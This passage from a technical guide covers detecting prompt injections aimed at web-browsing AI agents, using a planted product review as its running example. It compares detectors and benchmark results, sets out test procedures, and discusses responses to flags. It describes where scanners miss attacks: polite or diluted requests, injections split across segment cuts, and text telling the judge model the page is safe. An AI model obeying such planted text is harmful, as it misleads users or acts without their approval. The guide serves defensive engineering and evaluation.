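1. For each button, link or form field, a language model receives only the user's task and the path to that element. It decides whether the task requires the element. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence this decision, because the model never receives it.
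2. Another check works down the tree from the top and labels content as coming from the site's developers, users, hosted sellers or outside parties such as advertisers. When a heading such as "Reviews" marks the start of user content, everything below it gets the same label before the model reads any of it.
3. A separate model receives the task without the page and decides which kinds of content the task needs.
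4. Ordinary software removes the rest, makes some of what remains read-only and rejects any attempt to press a disabled button. If two checks disagree about an element, the stricter one applies.

In tests on simulated websites, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Villa and Tan also examined more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular sites. Only 1.2% lay on the path to something the agent could press, and in about 0.1% of cases no earlier heading or label showed that the content was untrusted.

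Prismata would not stop the attack on the kettle guide. A user who wants advice on kettles needs the reviews, so the planted one stays in the text as read-only content. Villa and Tan explicitly exclude reviews that steer the agent towards a product, because the attacker gains nothing beyond what the task already allows. The planted review could not make the agent place an order or send a message unless the task required that action.

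Withholding content also reduces the amount of text to scan. If the reviews fill 2,000 of the guide's 8,000 tokens and the user asks only about the warranty, removing them leaves 16 segments instead of 21 and removes the injection before the scan starts. However, withholding requires a language-model decision for every button and link, although Prismata reuses its labels on similar pages.

### Two stages on the kettle guide

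A two-stage scanner runs a cheap classifier on the whole page and sends only suspicious passages to a larger model. For the guide, with the planted instruction at tokens 5,360 to 5,399, it could work like this:

1. The classifier scores all 21 segments at a low threshold, one that flags 1% of clean segments. It flags the two segments that contain the instruction.
2. The software adds the neighbouring segment on each side and merges the four into one continuous passage, from token 4,584 to token 6,239.
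3. The larger model receives this passage of 1,656 tokens with the page title and the user's request, and answers a set of specific questions about it.
4. If it confirms the injection, the system flags the page. If the call fails, the page counts as unscanned.

The neighbours restore context that a cut may have removed, such as the introduction to a tutorial's sample attacks.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share $a$ of clean segments, and the larger model wrongly confirms a share $b$ of those. With independent errors, the false-positive rate for a page of $n$ segments is about

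$$F = 1 - (1 - ab)^n.$$

Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Liu used to judge tool outputs, can stand in for the larger model. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of the clean outputs on AgentDojo and caught 77.5% of the attacks. With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 6.7%, the false-positive rate for the guide's extracted text falls from 19.0% to 1.4%. The real rate would probably be higher, because on a clean page the larger model would receive only text that the classifier had already wrongly flagged, and both may wrongly flag the same tutorial.

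Recall also falls, because the system catches an attack only if the classifier gives it a high score and the larger model confirms it. If the classifier catches 90% of the attacks and the larger model confirms 77.5% of those, the system catches about 70%. Even a perfect larger model couldn't raise this above 90%, since it never receives the other 10%.

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches some of the missed attacks. But at a threshold that flags 5% of clean segments, about 66% of clean guides would go to the larger model and 6.8% would end up flagged. Attacks that the classifier scores near zero would still get through. These include the diluted instructions in Biswas's test and probably the polite kettle request, if the classifier detects only explicit attempts to override instructions.

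Another remedy is to select some passages by their origin, as WebSentinel does, and send every review to the larger model regardless of its score. This would catch a planted review that the classifier misses, provided the software can identify the reviews. The extra computation is manageable when strangers wrote only a small part of the page.

The larger model's prompt also matters. Liu asked the model whether the text tries to make the assistant perform actions or tasks that the user didn't request. On BIPIA, at a 1% false-positive rate, the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the attacks that, like the kettle review, change how the assistant answers the user's own question. A developer should therefore ask explicitly about text that addresses an AI assistant or dictates its answer. Liu didn't test such a prompt, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

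The injection can also work on the larger model, for instance if the review contains an instruction to report that everything is safe. The larger model should have no tools and no access to private data, and the software should accept only answers in a fixed format.

Two-stage scanning saves most of the computation. Reading all 8,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 trillion operations, not counting attention. A single flagged segment with its neighbours has 1,274 tokens, or about 1,500 with the request and the questions, and reading it takes about 21 trillion operations. Only 19% of clean guides need this step, so it adds an average of about 4 trillion operations per clean guide to the classifier's 2 trillion. The average wait barely changes, but guides that go to the larger model take noticeably longer.

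### Choosing between them

| Condition | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The classifier catches most attacks but flags too many clean pages | Two-stage scanning |
| Attacks run to several hundred tokens, and a detector has trained on long tool outputs | A 2,048-token window |
| The developer can run an 8-billion-parameter model on every page, and most attacks are explicit instructions | PIShield |
| The agent visits a few known sites where strangers can post | WebSentinel, with patterns for those sites |
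| The user needs the rest of an attacked page, which contains few instructions of its own | PISanitizer |
| The agent can spend money, send messages or change accounts | Prismata, alongside a scanner |

PromptLocate is too slow to run while a user waits, at least on long pages. It is better suited to investigating a page that another detector has already flagged, where a ten-minute wait matters less.

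A reasonable design for the kettle agent scores the extracted text with a detector trained on tool outputs, such as Horizon-Labs, and sends the flagged passages and all the reviews to a larger model. Reading 2,000 tokens of reviews takes about a quarter of the computation needed for the full text. An attack spread across the editors' text and a distant caption could still get through, and if that risk is serious enough, the larger model has to read the whole page.

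## Testing a scanner and acting on its flags

A developer who has chosen a classifier, a segment length and a threshold for the kettle agent still doesn't know how often the finished scanner will be wrong. The developer can't learn this from published scores, because most of them come from short texts that a classifier reads in one pass.

### Short prompts and long pages

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks in a collection of short prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean ones. Truncating the kettle guide's extracted text reduces recall to the roughly 6% calculated earlier. Splitting the text into 21 segments instead raises the false-positive rate for clean guides to about 10%, by the earlier formula, and dilution may still lower recall.

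*LongPIBench* measured the effect of length on MetaSecAlign 8B, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. The researchers kept the paper-review task and the attack the same and changed only the amount of harmless text. The attack succeeded 0% of the time when the model received the abstract, 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. This model resists injections instead of detecting them, but the result suggests that testing only on short inputs can miss failures on long ones.

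In the benchmark's code-review task, the attack's success also depended on its position. With no defence, it succeeded 53% of the time from the first line, 85% from the middle and 87% from the last line. A scanner that truncates long documents therefore drops the part where attacks on that task worked best.

### The October 2026 re-evaluation

In the comparison of fifteen detectors that supplied many of the figures above, Liu examined whether a public benchmark score predicts how a detector behaves inside an agent, and whether the score depends on overlap between the benchmark and the detector's training data. Mozilla.ai, for example, had concluded in a 2025 evaluation that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, based on e-mail and table tasks from BIPIA.

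AgentDojo and τ-bench list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so every output was harmless by construction. He then planted injections in the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as attacked if it differed from the clean run.

In the table, "cut" means the software truncated long inputs at that many tokens, and "split" means it scored them in segments under the maximum rule. Recall is at a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark. The last two columns give the share of clean tool outputs flagged at the default threshold.

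| Detector | Long input | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: τ-bench | Recall: BIPIA | Clean flagged: AgentDojo | Clean flagged: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | Cut, 2,048 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | Cut, 2,048 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | Cut, 512 | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Split, 512 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
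| Qualifire Sentinel | Cut, 2,048 | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Split, 512 | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant-L | Cut, 512 | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| JasperLS | Cut, 512 | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| Sentinel v2 | Cut, 2,048 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Sheltron | Split, 1,024 | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
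| Prompt Guard 1 | Split, 512 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | Cut, 512 | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | Cut, 512 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | Cut, 512 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Cut, 512 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recall, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, and neither value was statistically significant. For false positives, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. A developer can therefore learn something about false positives from tests on another agent, but not much about recall.

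PIGuard scored well on BIPIA because it had trained on the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of document. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's published training data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and 31% of BIPIA's clean e-mails, but none of the test-half attacks. Restricting the test to the test-half attacks lowered recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%, so PIGuard didn't simply memorise the attacks. Horizon-Labs, which leads on both agent benchmarks, had no overlap with any of the three benchmarks in the training sources that Liu searched.

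Such searches find only exact copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes another guard model, reports that 21.3% of one test set still overlapped with the training data after the model's developers tried to remove the overlap. Their search also found 27.1% overlap with a Russian set of injections but only 0.07% with an English translation of the same set.

PIGuard's poor result on AgentDojo comes mostly from clean outputs with very high scores. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated. At the default threshold, it flagged 73.1% of the attacked outputs and 20.0% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold enough to pass nearly all the clean outputs also let through nearly all the attacks.

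Liu handled long inputs as each model card directs, so the table compares detectors with their documented software, not the classifiers alone. If truncation removed an injection, the output still counted as attacked, and the detector's failure to flag it counted as a miss. A truncating detector also had only one chance of a false alarm per output, while Prompt Guard had one for every segment. Splitting outputs into segments might therefore improve ProtectAI v2's recall, but it would probably also raise its false-positive rate. Two truncating detectors may also have received different text, if one read 2,048 tokens and the other 512.

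Liu doesn't report how many outputs exceeded each window, so the size of this effect is unknown. The outputs also came from simulated tools, and real pages are messier. A developer comparing classifiers for web pages should use the same kind of segmentation for all of them and set a separate threshold for each.

### What WAInjectBench measures

In *WAInjectBench*, Yinuo Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on attacks designed for web agents. (Zhuowen Liu, who ran the comparison above, is a different researcher.) The benchmark contains 991 malicious and 2,707 clean pieces of text, such as comments, e-mails, image captions and parts of a page's interface, along with 2,022 malicious and 948 clean images.

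The table shows recall for three of their text detectors. PromptArmor uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains an injection, and DataSentinel is a language model trained for the known-answer test.

| Malicious text | Items | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted posts and issue reports | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% |
| E-mails and messages | 31 | 54.8% | 38.7% | 0% |
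| Instructions in web text | 114 | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Deceptive form elements, explicit instruction | 62 | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Deceptive form elements, no explicit instruction | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Image captions, explicit instruction | 94 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Image captions, no explicit instruction | 204 | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| All malicious text | 991 | 27.7% | 18.2% | 9.3% |

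All three detectors wrongly flagged few clean pieces (0.1%, 1.1% and 0.4%), so their main weakness here was recall. Prompt Guard 2 missed all 84 planted posts, the group closest to the kettle review. The detectors scored each piece separately, so cutting the text more carefully would not have helped. The form elements without explicit instructions contained text such as a label inviting the agent to enter an address, which offers little for a classifier to flag. The view made a large difference for pop-ups, with GPT-4o flagging 75% of the screenshots that contained them.

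The benchmark doesn't measure waiting times or errors on whole pages. Liu and colleagues estimate how often a combination of all their text detectors would wrongly flag a clean page. The combination wrongly flagged 2.48% of clean comments and issue reports, so with 6.7 pieces per page and independent errors, it would wrongly flag 15.5% of clean pages.

### A test on the agent's own pages

The following procedure tests the complete scanner on the pages it will meet.

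1. Save a random sample of pages the agent has opened, including the server's response and the exact text or image the model received. Don't limit the sample to pages that an existing classifier flagged or passed.
2. Add a separate group of articles about security. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a DeBERTa detector with an F1 of 98.8 on familiar data wrongly flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related inputs from outside sources.
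3. Divide the pages by website, using some sites to set thresholds and the others for the final test. Otherwise, the same menus and templates will appear in both parts.
4. Write several injections, including explicit commands and polite requests like the kettle review. Score each one alone, along with the harmless control sentence described earlier.
5. Insert each injection into a copy of a page's source, at a place where an attacker could write, and change nothing else. This gives every attacked page a clean twin, as in BrowseSafe++.
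6. Choose pages of different lengths, such as 1, 2–10, 11–30 and more than 30 segments. On pages with several segments, place injections near the start, in the middle, at the end and across a cut.
7. Put the pages on a local web server and let the agent's own tool fetch them. Run extraction, cutting, scoring and the combining rule exactly as in normal use, under a realistic load.
8. Record each page as flagged, clean or incomplete, along with the waiting time.

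Placing a test injection across a cut requires knowing where the segments start and end. In the kettle guide, one segment runs from token 4,966 to 5,475 and the next starts at 5,348. A 40-token instruction starting at 5,328 crosses the start of the second segment, but the first contains all of it. If recall falls for injections placed this way, the overlap may not be working. Neither segment contains all of a 200-token instruction starting at 5,300. The first contains 176 of its tokens and the second 152, so this case tests how well the classifier detects a partial attack.

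For each attacked page, the developer should check whether the injection is still in the text that the agent and the scanner each receive. If extraction removed it from both, the attack failed before the scan and belongs in a separate count. If only the agent received it, the scanner missed it.

Comparing each attacked page with its clean twin shows whether the injection caused the flag. Suppose the scanner flags 70 of 100 attacked pages and 20 of their clean twins. If the attacked versions of those 20 were all flagged too, the injection changed the verdict in only 50 pairs.

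A test report should give recall by page length, injection position and view, and the page false-positive rate by page length. It should also give waiting times for the median page and the slowest 1%. An overall average can hide a serious weakness. If recall is 90% on short pages and 30% on long ones, a test set with three short pages for every long one gives an overall recall of 75%. Results from any fixed set of injections also overstate protection against attackers who revise their text until it works.

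### How many pages to test

If the true page false-positive rate is $p$ and the test pages are independent, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ pages is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a scanner raises no false alarms on 3,000 clean pages, that supports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The same result on 300 pages supports only a rate below 1%. The table shows how much a few false alarms raise these limits.

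| False alarms in 3,000 clean pages | Observed rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The limit applies separately to each length group. If only 300 of the 3,000 pages are long, the test can't show that the rate for long pages is below 0.1%. Pages from the same site tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of pages from different sites.

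Estimating recall takes fewer pages because its target is less extreme. If the scanner catches 80 of 100 attacked pages, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, and if it catches 320 of 400, from about 76% to 84%. Four lengths and four positions make 16 combinations, so testing 100 attacked pages for each would require 1,600 pages per view, with 400 at each length. Pages that fit in one segment have no cut between segments, so one combination needs a substitute position. Placing the attack at each of the four positions in the same 100 pages gives 400 attacked copies, but not 400 independent tests.

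Testing on too few clean pages also makes recall uncertain, because the clean pages set the threshold. One of Liu's language-model judges caught 55.3% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, with an interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. The test had 585 clean outputs, so the threshold depended on about six of them. Estimates of the longest waiting times are also uncertain with few pages, because the slowest 1% of 100 pages is a single page.

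### Responding to a flag

The developer has to decide what the agent does after a flag, and the best response depends on what a false alarm would cost.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a real injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block the page | The page, and sometimes the whole task | Nothing, if the system blocks every view of it |
| Remove the flagged segments | Part of the page | Act through any part the scanner missed |
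| Ask the user | An interruption | Whatever the agent can do, if the user lets it through |
| Continue without the power to act | Any action the task needed | Change the agent's answer |

Blocking a flagged page does little harm when the agent can find another kettle guide, but if the user asked for a summary of that particular page, the task fails. In the earlier example with one attacked page in 10,000, the scanner raised about 233 false alarms for each injection it caught. At that rate, blocking does more good than harm only if the expected harm from an injection, allowing for the chance that the agent would have ignored it, is more than 233 times the harm of losing a clean page. This may be true for an agent that can transfer money, but probably not for one that only recommends kettles.

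Removing only the flagged segments keeps more of the page. If both segments containing the 40-token instruction score high, deleting them removes 892 tokens, or 11% of the guide's text. Deleting only the 128 tokens they share removes 1.6%, but can leave part of a longer attack behind. The software should put a neutral marker in the gap and scan the remaining text again.

Removal also depends on finding the whole attack. *LongPIBench* tested a system that detected attacks with DataSentinel, located the injected passage with PromptLocate, and deleted it. Attacks on the synthetic documents still succeeded 32–56% of the time, down from 94–100% without a defence. Removal therefore suits a single suspicious review on a trusted site better than a page whose owner may be the attacker.

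Asking the user works only when flags are rare. Someone who sees hundreds of false warnings for each real one will probably start approving actions without reading the warnings. The question should show the flagged passage as plain text, name its source and state which action the agent is about to take. The software should write the question without using the agent's model, which the injection may already have influenced. An agent that runs unattended needs another way to respond to flags because it has no user to ask.

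An agent that continues without the power to act can read the flagged page but can't send messages, buy anything, change files or open new addresses. A false alarm barely affects a user who only wants information, but it stops a purchase. The restriction has to last as long as the page or any notes based on it remain in the model's input.

This doesn't protect the answer, so the agent could still recommend the planted kettle. Chen and colleagues tested revised injections against agents. Attacks on the answer succeeded 81% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 41% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 29% and 8% for attacks meant to change something outside the answer. Recognising an attack also doesn't ensure that the agent's own model will resist it. Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in a separate detection test.

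The kettle agent could sensibly use two thresholds. If a score passes the lower one, the software stops the agent from taking actions. If it passes the higher one, the software removes the flagged review and scans the rest of the page again, then blocks the page if the second scan also produces a flag. The developer should test the thresholds and responses together, since each response changes what the agent can do and what the user loses.

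### Text that nobody scanned

As with timeouts, a scan that misses text because of truncation or a failed request never counts as clean. The scanner should report the result as "incomplete" and state its coverage, which is the share of the agent's text that it scored.

Leaving incomplete pages out of the test results makes a scanner look better than it is. In a made-up test:

| | Flagged | Clean | Incomplete | Total |
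|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pages | 150 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean pages | 19 | 931 | 50 | 1,000 |

Excluding the incomplete pages gives a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. If the system lets those pages through, it stops 75% of attacked pages. If it blocks them, it stops 85%, but it also blocks 6.9% of clean pages. A developer needs to publish all three outcomes and state what the system does with incomplete pages.

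### What to log

Each scan's log should contain enough to reproduce the decision:

- the web address, the time, the view and a hash of the exact content the agent received
- the versions of the extractor, tokenizer and classifier, with the segment length, overlap and thresholds
- each segment's position and unrounded score
- the coverage, and the reason for any missing segment
- the verdict, the response, and any action the agent took or attempted afterwards
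- a reviewer's later judgement of whether the page contained an injection

The log of flagged passages may contain text from private e-mails or documents, so the developer should limit who can read it and delete entries after a fixed period. It may also contain working injections, which could affect any language model that later reads it. A reviewer should also check a random sample of pages that passed, because the log doesn't include attacks the scanner missed.
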